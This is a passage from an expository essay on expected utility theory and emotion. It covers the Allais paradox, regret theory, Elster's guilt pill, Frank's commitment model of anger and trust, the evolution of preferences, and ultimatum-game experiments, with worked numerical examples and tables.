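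Intervening in the brain is a better way to answer the first objection than recording from it. In 2020 Padoa-Schioppa and three colleagues reported that electrically stimulating monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex changed the animals' choices between juices in ways that fitted the values the researchers thought the neurons represented. But in 2017 Matthew Gardner and colleagues had switched off part of this region in rats and found that this did not change the rats' choices between flavoured food pellets. The rats already knew the options well, so they may not have needed to work out any values. A rat's frontal lobe is also very different from a monkey's.

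Evidence from people with brain damage suggests that the ventromedial frontal lobe has a more specialised role than providing a general scale of value. Pelletier and Fellows (2019), in *A Critical Role for Human Ventromedial Frontal Lobe in Value Comparison*, taught people the worth of unfamiliar objects. Patients with ventromedial damage had trouble when an object's worth depended on how its features combined, but not when each feature had a worth of its own. So the region may matter most when an object's worth differs from the summed worth of its features.

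Later work has supported both sides. In 2023 Simone Ferrari-Toniolo and Wolfram Schultz reported that the responses of single orbitofrontal neurons in monkeys varied widely and often did not match the values inferred from the animals' choices, while the responses of the whole population matched them well. If there is a common scale, it may therefore exist across large groups of cells. In 2024 Aster Perkins, Zachary Gillis and Erin Rich gave monkeys choices between drinks that differed in sweetness and probability of delivery. Two bars on a screen represented these qualities for each drink. For some bars longer meant better, and for others it meant worse. The monkeys chose less accurately when the two sweetness bars, or the two probability bars, followed opposite rules, but not when the two bars for a single drink did. This suggests that they were at least partly comparing sweetness with sweetness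 and probability with probability, instead of working out a total for each drink.

How much this matters to utility theory depends on what the person does with the comparisons. Suppose someone choosing a flat gives size twice as much weight as quietness. One flat scores 8 for size and 3 for quietness, and another scores 5 and 7. She can add up the weighted scores for each flat, which gives 19 and 17. Or she can compare the flats feature by feature, so that the first gains 2 × 3 for size and loses 4 for quietness. The first flat wins by 2 either way, so nobody could tell from her choices which method she used.

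It is different if she simply takes whichever flat wins on more features:

| | Size | Quietness | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Flat Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Flat Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Flat X beats Y on size and quietness, Y beats Z on size and light, and Z beats X on quietness and light. If she picks the flat that wins on more features, she chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, so no utility function over the three flats fits her choices. The neuroscience is relevant to the axioms only if it shows that people use a rule like this one, and economists could find that out by watching people choose flats.

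### A method of choosing and a standard for choices

Decision theorists can reply that Simon, de Sousa, Gros and Damasio describe how people reach decisions, while the axioms are a standard for the decisions they reach. A person who decides by her feelings may still end up with preferences that satisfy all four axioms.

The standard can even explain why going by feeling is a good method. Suppose Gros's tribe finds a welcoming valley worth 80 units of food. Surveying the region would turn up a place worth 90 on average, but would use up 15 units' worth of hunting time. Settling in the valley is then worth 80 and surveying 75, so going by feeling has the higher expected utility, though nobody in the tribe calculates it. If pretty valleys tended to flood, the method would do worse by the same standard. Critics also need some such standard to say that the healthy investors were wrong to hold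 back after a losing toss, or that Damasio's patients managed their lives badly.

The critic may object that nobody can know what a survey is worth without doing at least part of it, and that deciding how long to deliberate itself takes deliberation. This is a serious problem for anyone who recommends calculating expected utilities. It is less serious for someone who uses them only to assess choices, because the valley can be the better choice even if nobody can prove it.

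The reply doesn't refute all of Gros's claim. The axioms don't specify what people should want, so they would allow the parent to stop caring whether the child enjoyed the game. Most human goals may well come from emotion. But that would make emotion a source of utility functions, and the critic still needs a case where acting on emotion is both reasonable and inconsistent.

### When reason gives no answer

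De Sousa suggested that emotion is most useful where reason leaves a question open. For example, the day after Damasio's patient drove so calmly over the ice, Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit, a few days apart. The patient took out his diary and spent almost half an hour going through previous engagements, the possible weather and anything else that might favour one date over the other. When Damasio told him to come on the second date, he agreed at once. Most people would have felt bored or embarrassed long before then and picked one.

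The social theorist Jon Elster, who discusses the idea in *Alchemies of the Mind* (1999), doubts with good reason that emotions fill such gaps. Fear and anger affect choices just as strongly when the evidence clearly favours one option, as seems to have happened with the healthy investors. The patient didn't need an emotion to choose a date, either. Once he recognised that the difference between the dates was worth less than half an hour of his time, he could have tossed a coin.

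Elster had already made a similar point about custody disputes in *Solomonic Judgements* (1989). When two parents are about equally fit to raise a child, a court may spend months looking for a small difference between them, and the dispute can hurt the child more than the wrong decision would. He suggested tossing a coin might be better. A judge who followed her feelings would also end the case quickly, but she might favour the more charming parent and come to believe the evidence supported her choice.

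However, a coin seems a poor way to choose between the lives of a clarinettist and a lawyer. If the thought of playing in an orchestra excites the woman and the thought of a courtroom doesn't, her feeling may be evidence about which life would suit her. If so, she should weigh it like any other evidence. She should give it less weight if she has just come home from a wonderful concert, because a passing feeling can influence a choice about the future, as it did when the office workers in Amsterdam let their hunger on one afternoon affect what they ordered for the following week.

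## Regret, guilt and feelings about the choice itself

If a woman gives up music for the law and later regrets it, her regret depends on the career she turned down as well as the one she chose. Guilt and pride also depend on what a person could have done instead. The simplest version of expected utility theory can't account for these feelings, because it treats $100 as worth the same to someone whatever she passed up to get it. Theorists can include the feelings by counting them as part of the outcome, and they usually test this approach on Allais's pair of choices between gambles.

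### The Allais paradox

Savage presented Allais's choices as bets on a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First choice: Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Second choice: Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Second choice: Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because it makes them rich for certain. They also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because it offers five times the money for almost the same chance. No utility function over sums of money fits both preferences. If $0 has a utility of 0, preferring Gamble 1 means that

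u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.89 × u($500,000)

Subtracting 0.89 × u($500,000) from both sides leaves 0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000). But preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means the opposite, that 0.10 × u($2,500,000) > 0.11 × u($500,000).

The table shows why this breaks independence. In each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever gamble a person takes, so by independence they should not affect her preference. Without that column, the two choices are identical.

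Savage came to regard his choice of Gambles 1 and 4 as a mistake. He reasoned that his choice between Gambles 3 and 4 mattered only if one of the first eleven tickets came up, and that in this case he would rather have $500,000 outright than ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000, so he should take Gamble 3 instead of Gamble 4. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, by Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, examines the structure of this argument in light of behavioural economists' claims to identify the "latent preferences" of people who violate the axioms. Savage may have formed a new preference rather than uncovered one he had held all along.

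### Writing regret into the outcome

Someone who doesn't want to follow Savage can defend both of her original choices by appealing to regret. If she takes Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1, she will regret giving up a guaranteed fortune. If she takes Gamble 4 and wins nothing, she has less to regret, because she would probably have won nothing with Gamble 3 either.

Suppose that, for her, nothing has a utility of 0, $500,000 has a utility of 10 and $2,500,000 has a utility of 12. Gamble 4 is then worth 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 and Gamble 3 is worth 0.11 × 10 = 1.1, so she takes Gamble 4. Without regret, Gamble 2 would be worth 0.10 × 12 + 0.89 × 10 = 10.1, slightly more than the 10 of the sure prize. Now suppose that ticket 1 in Gamble 2 gives her "nothing, with regret at having refused a sure prize", which has a utility of −20. Gamble 2 is then worth only 9.9, so she takes Gamble 1. One utility function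 fits both choices. Independence no longer requires the two choices to match, because Gambles 2 and 4 now give different outcomes on ticket 1.

This defence works only if the regret is severe. With these numbers, the utility of losing this way must be below −10, which makes it at least as bad as winning $500,000 is good. The regret must also be much milder in the second choice. If the same tickets decide Gambles 3 and 4, and she takes Gamble 4 and draws ticket 1, she will see that Gamble 3 would have paid her $500,000. If that hurts just as much, Gamble 4 is worth only 1.2 − 0.01 × 20 = 1.0, so she should take Gamble 3, and the conflict returns. The defence therefore works only if she minds losing a certain prize far more than losing a prize that was unlikely but would in fact have been hers.

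We can test whether regret has such effects by varying which results people expect to learn. In 1996 Marcel Zeelenberg and three colleagues asked participants to choose between a safer and a riskier gamble that they found about equally attractive. Everyone would learn the result of the gamble they chose. Participants tended to choose the riskier gamble if they would learn its result either way, and the safer one if they would learn that gamble's result either way. The money and the odds were the same in both cases, so a utility function of money alone can't explain the difference, but one that also includes the pain of knowing what one missed can.

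### Broome's limit on redescription

The same method can also reconcile preferences that don't involve risk. John Broome imagines Maurice, who prefers Rome to climbing in the Alps because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. His preferences form a circle unless we distinguish "home, having turned down the Alps" from "home, having turned down Rome".

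That distinction is plausible. But if theorists may draw a new distinction whenever they need one, transitivity will rule out nothing, and Hodgson's charge of emptiness will apply to the requirements of rationality too. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović takes up Broome's warning and criticises attempts to save the axioms by describing outcomes more finely.

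Broome answers in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that a theorist may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's two ways of staying at home can count as different outcomes because it is rational to mind being a coward. But nobody can excuse inconsistent choices by distinguishing a $500,000 prize won with an odd ticket from one won with an even ticket, since it isn't rational to mind which it was.

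Regret is a harder case. If Gamble 2 was a good bet, the woman who draws ticket 1 was unlucky and has no reason to blame herself, so her regret may be unreasonable. But it will still hurt, and it is rational to avoid pain. Someone with an unreasonable fear of flying has a good reason to take the train. Regret therefore seems to meet Broome's condition as long as the woman would really feel it. The case is weaker for the bare fact that she refused a sure prize, if she has no feelings about it.

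Broome thinks his condition is a problem for the popular view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, calls this view moderate Humeanism, after David Hume. Broome objects that coherence rules out nothing until we know which differences between outcomes it is rational to care about, and that a Humean has no right to call it irrational to care about any of them. Mamou thinks this argument has some force but does not undermine moderate Humeanism.

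A Humean could count two outcomes as different for Maurice if he prefers one to the other. But he can never reveal such a preference by choosing, because nobody can offer him a choice between staying at home having refused only the Alps and staying at home having refused only Rome. We would have to ask him, and an economist who accepts only choices as evidence can't use his answer.

### Outcomes that could not happen

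Savage's theory creates a more formal obstacle because it requires a person to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including impossible ones. This requirement already troubled the husband in Aumann's letter. The assignments must include, for each outcome, an act that produces it in every state. Savage uses these artificial acts to derive utilities and probabilities from the person's preferences.

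This causes no problem when the outcomes are amounts of money, since we can easily imagine a bet that pays $10 whatever happens. But suppose we add "nothing, with regret at having refused a sure $500,000" to the list of outcomes. Then there must be an act that leaves the woman with this regret whichever ticket comes up. Suppose her only alternative is a bet that pays $10 on ticket 1 and nothing otherwise. Neither option offers a sure $500,000, so she can't have refused it, yet the theory requires her to consider an act that would make her regret doing so.

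The husband's impossible outcome (being bereaved while his wife was alive) conflicted with the state of the world, whereas the woman's conflicts with her options.

One response is to include only the feeling in the outcome. An act that always made someone feel as if she had refused a fortune would be bizarre but possible, since a drug or a false memory could cause the feeling. This helps with regret, but not with Maurice if he minds being a coward rather than feeling like one.

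Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory avoids the problem more thoroughly by assigning utilities to statements that might be true, such as "I take Gamble 2 and draw ticket 1", so the woman doesn't have to rank impossible combinations. But her preferences may then fit more than one set of probabilities, so they reveal less about her beliefs than Savage wanted.

### Regret theory

In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden put regret into the rule for choosing instead. In their theory, u(x) is what an outcome would be worth to someone if she received it without having chosen it. If she gets x, and the other option would have given her y, the outcome is worth

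m(x, y) = u(x) + R(u(x) − u(y))

where R is negative when she has missed something better, and positive or zero when she has done better than she would have otherwise. She prefers the option with the higher average value of m. If options A and B have utilities aᵢ and bᵢ in state i, which has probability pᵢ, she prefers A when

p₁·Q(a₁ − b₁) + p₂·Q(a₂ − b₂) + … + pₙ·Q(aₙ − bₙ) > 0

where Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d). If R is always zero, this is the rule of expected utility. Loomes and Sugden assumed that large differences count for more than their share, so that Q(2), for example, is more than twice Q(1).

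Suppose that a person's regret equals the square of the utility she missed, and that she gets no extra pleasure from having chosen well. For positive differences, Q(d) is then d + d². With the utilities we used earlier, Gamble 2 beats the sure prize by 2 on ten tickets, which counts for 0.10 × 6 = 0.6 in its favour. It loses by 10 on one ticket, which counts for 0.01 × 110 = 1.1 against it, so she takes the sure prize.

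In the second choice, if separate draws decide Gambles 3 and 4, the chance that only Gamble 4 would win is 8.9%, the chance that only Gamble 3 would win is 9.9%, and the chance that both would win is 1.1%. The total in favour of Gamble 4 is 0.089 × 156 + 0.011 × 6, or about 13.95, compared with 0.099 × 110 = 10.89 for Gamble 3. She therefore takes Gamble 4, which completes Allais's pattern.

But if the same tickets determine the outcomes of both gambles, the differences between them are the same as in the first choice, and she should take Gamble 3. Regret theory therefore predicts that the pattern will disappear when people compare the gambles ticket by ticket, while a theory based only on the odds of each gamble predicts no change. Experiments found such effects. But in 1993 Chris Starmer and Sugden reported that much of the effect arose because people gave more weight to an event when the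 experimenter listed it as two separate events, which has nothing to do with regret.

The theory also allows preferences to form a circle. Suppose that three states are equally likely, and that three options have these utilities:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each option has an expected utility of 2, so an expected utility maximiser would be indifferent. But A is worse than B by 1 in two states and better by 2 in the third. If she gives a difference of 2 more than twice the weight of a difference of 1, she prefers A to B. For the same reason, she prefers B to C (B is better by 2 in state 2) and C to A (C is better by 2 in state 1).

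Her preferences are intransitive but still systematic. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, derived a form of the theory from axioms similar to Savage's, dropping transitivity and strengthening some of the others. For choices among more than two acts, he let the preference between any two depend on what else is available. This is reasonable if people care about what they pass up, since choosing A over B brings different regrets from choosing A over C. In our example, the three options are symmetrical when all are available, so she has no reason to favour one.

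A theorist who wanted to keep transitivity could treat these as different outcomes, as we did with Maurice's stays at home. Regret theory has the advantage of specifying how large each regret should be, so experiments can count against it, and some have. In 1991 Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found circular choices more often in the direction the theory predicts than in the other. But in 2015 Aurélien Baillon, Han Bleichrodt and Alessandra Cillo measured each participant's utilities and sensitivity to regret, then used these measurements to design choices that should have been circular if the theory was right. They found few circular choices, and no more than random error could explain. People may well dislike regret without weighing it in a way that makes their preferences circular.

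### Elster's guilt pill

Both approaches treat regret as a loss of utility. Economists often treat guilt the same way, saying an honest person doesn't steal because the guilt would outweigh the gain. In *Emotions and Economic Theory*, Elster (1998) asked how an emotion and self-interest interact when they favour different actions, and objected to treating guilt as just another loss of utility.

Suppose a student would like to steal a library book that is worth $40 to her, but would suffer guilt equivalent to losing $60, so she leaves it. Someone then offers her a pill for $5 that removes all guilt. If guilt matters only as a $60 loss, she should buy the pill and steal the book, for a net gain of $35. Elster thinks nobody who could be deterred by guilt would do this. She would think that taking a pill in order to steal was about as bad as stealing, and would feel guilty about buying it.

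A defender of the cost view can count that guilt too. The student still has her conscience when she decides whether to buy the pill, so if buying it would cause her $60 worth of guilt, she is better off refusing. This fits her behaviour, and the same reasoning would apply to a second pill that removed guilt about buying the first. But it doesn't explain why buying a pill should make her feel guilty. The obvious answer is that she thinks stealing is wrong, and by buying the pill she would be arranging to steal.

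Another reply is that utility doesn't have to measure feelings. The student may rank "I steal the book and feel fine" below "I leave the book", and so refuse the pill even if it is free. Her guilt then shows what she cares about, rather than being the thing she is trying to avoid. Elster's argument is powerful against economists who treat guilt as a penalty, but it doesn't show that the student lacks a utility function.

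The pill also helps distinguish motives. A driver who feels guilty about an accident that wasn't her fault might take it gratefully, because she doesn't think she deserves the guilt. The woman facing Allais's gambles could be offered a pill against regret. If she would take it and then choose Gamble 2, regret was what held her back. If she would still choose the sure $500,000, she wants certainty for some other reason, and including regret in the description of the outcome misstates her motive even though it fits her choices.

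In *Elster's Eclecticism in Analyzing Emotion* (2021), the psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that emotions are rewarding in some way and compete for a person's attention with everything else she could be doing. He therefore questions the assumption that emotions simply happen to people. When another driver cuts him off, he notices himself considering whether to ignore it or get angry, partly based on which he expects to be more rewarding. People pay to be frightened by films, and actors learn to produce emotions almost at will. In an experiment he published with Bernard Engel in 1974, heart rate had come to rise at a signal that predicted an electric shock, and training with rewards reversed this response. This suggests that even responses that look like reflexes can depend on reward.

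It is harder to see why anyone would be drawn to guilt. Ainslie compares unpleasant emotions to addictions, which are rewarding enough in the moment to be repeated but that people would rather avoid when they look ahead. In his account, remembering a past choice tempts a person to imagine that it went differently, which produces regret or guilt. He thinks such emotions are consistent with a theory in which people choose according to the rewards they expect.

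If he is right, the student's own attention helps to keep her guilt going, so guilt isn't like a fine she must pay after stealing. This makes her refusal of the pill more puzzling, since people are usually glad of a cure for an unwanted habit. One explanation is that she needs her guilt later. If she takes the pill today, she can expect to take it the next time she is tempted, and she will lose a motive that has kept her out of trouble. This can justify refusing even a cheap pill, but it makes honesty a matter of prudence. Elster could instead offer her a pill that worked once and left her with no memory of it, and many honest people would still refuse.

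### When choosing itself causes guilt

Guilt also makes it difficult to tell from people's choices what would be good for them. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) illustrates this with an example from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would love to have all of it, but she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she always divides it equally. She wishes that someone else would decide and give her everything.

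We can compare her with another woman, Nora, who dislikes seeing her friend go without, whoever is responsible. Their utilities might be as follows:

| | Norma | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses an equal split | 5 | 5 |
| Chooses to keep everything | 2 | 2 |
| Someone else imposes an equal split | 5 | 5 |
| Someone else gives her everything | 10 | 2 |

The two women make the same choices, even when they can hand the decision to someone who will certainly give them all the money. Norma would refuse because she could have split the money and so would still feel responsible, and Nora would refuse too. Yet a government that wanted to do what was best for each woman should treat them differently.

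Bernheim and colleagues state the problem in general terms. Let U(X, x) be the utility of picking option x from a set of options X. If we add the same number to the utility of every option in a set, the person will still pick the same option. Her choices therefore show how she ranks the options within a set, but not whether she would be better off with a different set. Different states of mind produce the same behaviour, as with Adam, Ben and Carl, whose bets could not show how much they loved their wives.

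To solve this, the researchers combined choices with reports of feelings. In 2021 they recruited 2,800 people for an online experiment in which participants divided small sums with a partner. In one round, for example, a participant could take $2 and leave her partner $0.50, or take $4 and leave nothing. Across seven such choices, between 32% and 83% of participants took the fairer option, depending on how much it gave the partner and how much it cost the participant. In other rounds a computer imposed the same divisions. Participants rated how much guilt, pride, happiness and overall satisfaction each division caused them, how satisfied they were with the money, and how fair and how unfair the division felt.

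Bernheim and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much weight people gave each feeling, applied these weights to the ratings from the computer's rounds, and converted the results into dollars. Guilt, a sense of unfairness and satisfaction with the money all helped predict choices even after the researchers accounted for happiness and overall satisfaction, so participants were not simply choosing whatever would make them happiest.

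Participants benefited more from the same division when the computer chose it than when they chose it themselves. The table shows the average difference in dollars.

| | Less equal division | More equal division |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chose, and did not show the alternative | $1.03 | $0.37 |
| Computer chose, and showed the alternative | $0.76 | $0.17 |

The $0.17 figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so participants who knew the alternative were about as well off with a fair division whether they or the computer had chosen it. Most of the gain from an unequal division remained, which suggests that participants disliked being responsible for that division, not just knowing what their partners had missed.

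In some rounds, participants could avoid the decision by taking a fixed sum, and their partners would never learn that there had been a decision to make. Participants valued this at about $1.15 more than openly choosing to keep the same amount, but less than receiving it from the computer, evidently because avoiding the decision still felt like a choice.

These findings matter for public policy because economists sometimes infer how much redistribution people want from how much they give away themselves. People who give to avoid guilt may not want someone else to give on their behalf. According to Bernheim and colleagues, inferring preferences from giving would overstate the share of participants who were better off with the more equal division. The overstatement would be between 7% and a little over 15%, depending on the sums involved.

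The experiment offers some support for a fixed utility function, if it is a function of feelings rather than money. Weights estimated from the rounds in which participants could avoid the decision also predicted their choices in the ordinary rounds quite accurately. But the stakes were at most a few dollars, and the dollar figures depend on people's ratings of their own feelings on five-point scales.

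The method also assumes that people ultimately care only about their own states of mind, including how they feel about what happens to others. Elster's pill challenges this assumption. By the method's measure, a free and harmless guilt pill would be good for Norma, who wants the money but is held back by her conscience. It would be just as good for the student in the library, even though she would refuse it because she doesn't want to be a thief.

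## Anger, loyalty and altruism in dealings with other people

The student who refuses the guilt pill gives up a $40 book, but she benefits if other people know what she is like, because a friend can then lend her his keys and the librarian can leave her alone with the rare books. Anger can also benefit people if it frightens off those who would otherwise take advantage of them. Several economists have argued that such emotions make people act against their interests on particular occasions but leave them better off overall.

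### A briefcase worth $200

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining, noticed that losing control can be an advantage. In *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, Reed and DeScioli (2017) illustrate this with a house seller who rages at a low offer and storms out. A calm seller would take a low price if the alternative was no sale, and a buyer who knows this can hold out. If the seller is too angry to accept, the buyer has to pay more or lose the house. A general who burns the bridges behind his army uses the same trick, because his enemies may retreat if they know he can't.

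Robert Frank built a theory of the emotions on this idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In one of his examples, a thief wants a man's $200 briefcase. If the thief takes it, the owner can get it back by going to court, but he will lose $300 in earnings that day.

| | What he does if robbed | Loss if robbed | What a thief who knows him does | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating owner | Lets it go | $200 | Steals the briefcase | $200 |
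| Vengeful owner | Goes to court | $300 | Leaves it alone | $0 |

The vengeful owner need not violate any axiom. If seeing the thief punished is worth $150 to him, going to court costs him a net $150, while letting the briefcase go costs $200. Collins, in *Emotions*, gives a similar example of a customer who threatens to complain about bad service. Complaining is worth −1 to her and keeping quiet is worth 1, so the company can ignore the threat. If complaining also gives her 3 units of satisfaction, it is worth 2, so the company has to take the threat seriously and gives her good service.

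Both of these people can have a fixed utility function. The calculating owner also has one, but he cares only about money and ends up with less of it. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) asks whether a self-interested person would therefore want a conscience, and describes how tastes can help people by binding them to actions they will later find unattractive. Expected utility theory takes a person's preferences as given, so it can't be used to determine which tastes are worth having.

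The emotion also has to respond to what the other person does. In *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), Jack Hirshleifer made this point by distinguishing anger and gratitude, which respond to a person's actions, from lasting love or hatred. If the owner hated the thief and would take him to court on any pretext, the thief would have no reason to leave the briefcase alone.

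### Reading other people's tempers

A bad temper protects the owner only if thieves know about it. If they recognise it with probability q, and steal from him whenever they don't, he loses 300 × (1 − q) dollars on average. The calculating owner loses $200, so the temper leaves him better off than the calculating owner only if thieves recognise it more than a third of the time.

A vengeful look must also be hard to fake. If calculating owners could easily look vengeful, they would get the same protection as truly vengeful ones without ever going to court. Thieves would then learn to ignore the look, and the truly vengeful would lose their protection too. Frank's example of a hard-to-fake signal is the blush. It can embarrass a liar, but others are more willing to trust someone known to blush.

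He used an example about trust to show why honest people and cheats might coexist. Two partners each get 4 if both are honest and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 6 and the honest partner gets nothing. An honest person can give up 1 to check potential partners and deal only with someone honest, which leaves her with 3. If she doesn't check, she gets 4 times the share of honest people in the population, so checking is worthwhile only if that share is below 75%. Above 75%, nobody checks and cheats do better than honest people. Below 75%, honest people check and deal only with one another, so cheats get only 2. The population therefore settles at about 75% honest.

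Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, argue that this kind of theory depends on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea of "constrained maximization", which they think has not survived criticism. Gauthier held that a rational person would cooperate with others who were disposed to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them. But Frank's example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

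Frank's example can avoid this difficulty if guilt changes her utilities. Suppose she feels guilt worth −3 when she cheats an honest partner. Cheating him is then worth 3 instead of 6, so she prefers to be honest and get 4. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma in money, but not in utility, and she doesn't have to act against her own preferences.

To test whether people's faces reveal their intentions, Reed and DeScioli filmed players talking before a prisoner's dilemma. Players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate. This held for both genuine smiles, which involve the muscle around the eye, and put-on ones. The partners of players who smiled more were not reliably more cooperative, although other experiments have found that they are.

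The result for put-on smiles suggests that a signal can be informative without being very hard to fake. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), in *Predictable and Predictive Emotions*, discuss evidence that people who have broken a stranger's trust often use promises and apologies effectively, and these are also easy to fake. Frank's condition may therefore be too strict, at least as long as most people who apologise mean it.

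Frank also thought the feeling had to be sincere. According to Kohn's critical review, *Altruism Within Egoism*, Frank required that the satisfaction of doing right not depend on the prospect of later gain. Kohn objects that Frank worked much harder to show that people can read emotions than to show that the benefits explain why people act on them. The benefits could explain how a temper evolved even if the angry man isn't seeking them, just as fitness can explain a taste for food even if the diner isn't seeking fitness. But the briefcase example doesn't show that tempers did evolve for this reason.

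### Preferences that evolve in games

In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced what is now called the *indirect evolutionary approach* to studying this question. The theorist gives each type of person a utility function and works out how people with those functions would play a game. But reproduction depends only on the material payoffs, such as food or money. A type spreads if its preferences lead to behaviour that brings in more of these, whether or not people of that type care about them.

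Applied to Frank's example, the method shows why recognition matters so much. If thieves can recognise vengeful owners, those owners lose nothing while the others lose $200 each, so the vengeful type spreads. Now suppose all owners look alike, and that going to court costs the thief the equivalent of $1,000. If a share v of owners is vengeful, stealing pays when

200 × (1 − v) > 1,000 × v

which means when v is below one-sixth. Thieves then rob everyone, and the vengeful type dies out because its members lose $300 each instead of $200. If v is above one-sixth, thieves leave everyone alone, and the calculating owners enjoy the protection for free. An occasional reckless theft is then enough to make the vengeful type shrink, until stealing pays again.

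More general models give much the same result. When people meet at random and know one another's preferences, selection usually favours something other than pure self-interest, though self-interest usually prevails when preferences are private. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007) gives conditions for working out which preferences survive, and applies them to overconfidence and to preferences that depend on how others fare.

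Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya gave the most complete treatment in 2007. To illustrate it, suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses hare always gets 2, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Both do best if they both hunt stag, but if everyone else hunts hare, nobody gains by switching alone.

Suppose a population of hare hunters gains a few newcomers who like hunting stag together but are willing to hunt hare with anyone else. If people can see one another's preferences, the newcomers get 4 when they meet each other and 2 otherwise, so they spread. Dekel and colleagues proved that when preferences are visible, only efficient outcomes can be stable. When preferences are hidden, any stable outcome must be a *Nash equilibrium* of the material game, meaning nobody could get a higher material payoff by changing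 her behaviour alone. Hunting hare is then stable, because a newcomer who tries to hunt stag will almost always do so alone. In this case people act as if they were selfish, even though they need not be.

*A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) examines cases between these extremes. Dekel and colleagues had found that an equilibrium like hunting hare can become unstable even if people very rarely see one another's preferences, provided that what they see is fully reliable. If two newcomers recognise each other in one meeting out of a hundred, their average payoff is 2.02 instead of 2. Pardo shows that the equilibrium stays stable when the signal is almost uninformative, however often people receive it. If 1% of hunters are newcomers, and 60% of newcomers wear a feather compared with 40% of others, someone with a feather is still a hare hunter more than 98% of the time.

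In these models the theorist decides how visible people's preferences are. Larry Samuelson argued in 2001 that a satisfactory theory should also explain that visibility. If loyal people do well, others have a reason to imitate the visible signs of loyalty. Whether loyalty survives may therefore depend on whether people improve at detecting imitators faster than imitators improve at deceiving them.

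### Turning down free money

Economists have looked for such emotions with the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the other accepts, they divide it that way, and if she refuses, both get nothing. Someone who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. When strangers play once and anonymously, neither can gain a reputation for being tough.

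In industrial societies, proposers offer about 44% on average, and responders often refuse offers below 20%. In 2001, Joseph Henrich and six colleagues, including Herbert Gintis, reported on games in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries. The stakes were usually at least a day's wages. The table shows five of the groups.

| | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
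| Hadza, small camps (Tanzania) | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 51% | 0 of 51 |

The highest average offer, 58%, came from Lamalera in Indonesia, where people hunt whales in large crews and share the catch. Among the Gnau and the neighbouring Au, some people refused offers of more than half. In these societies, accepting a large gift puts the recipient under an obligation. How much people gained by cooperating outside the family and how much they bought and sold in markets together accounted for 68% of the variation in average offers between groups.

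These results are strong evidence against the claim that everyone maximises money. But, as Gintis insisted, they are not evidence against the claim that everyone maximises utility, because a responder may care how the money is divided. Suppose her utility is the amount she gets minus half of any amount by which the proposer gets more. If he offers her $2 out of $10, accepting would give her a utility of 2 − ½ × 6 = −1, so she refuses and gets 0. If he offers $3, accepting gives her 3 − ½ × 4 = 1, so she accepts. The differences between groups suggest that no single function of this kind describes all human beings, but each person could still have her own.

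If anger makes a refusal more likely, showing it should bring better offers. In another experiment that Reed and DeScioli describe, proposers dividing $1 first saw a written demand and a short video of the responder, who was actually an actress. When she demanded 70%, proposers offered more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded 50%, her expression made no difference, presumably because proposers already believed that she would refuse anything less. The anger made a doubtful threat credible, as Schelling's argument implies. But the actress had been trained to produce the expression on demand, so a brief look of anger can be faked.

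### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

People also care why they got a bad offer. In 2003 Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher limited proposers to two possible offers. One of them always gave the proposer 8 points and the responder 2.

| Other offer the proposer could have made | Refusals of the 8–2 offer |
|---|---|
| 5 each | 44% |
| 2 for himself, 8 for the responder | 27% |
| None (8–2 was the only possible offer) | 18% |
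| 10 for himself, 0 for the responder | 9% |

The responder was offered the same 2 points each time, so a utility function that depends only on the final division can't explain why refusals varied from 9% to 44%. The pattern makes sense if people are angrier with someone who could easily have been fair. A theorist can fit this pattern by including the proposer's alternatives in the outcome, as with Maurice and the Alps.

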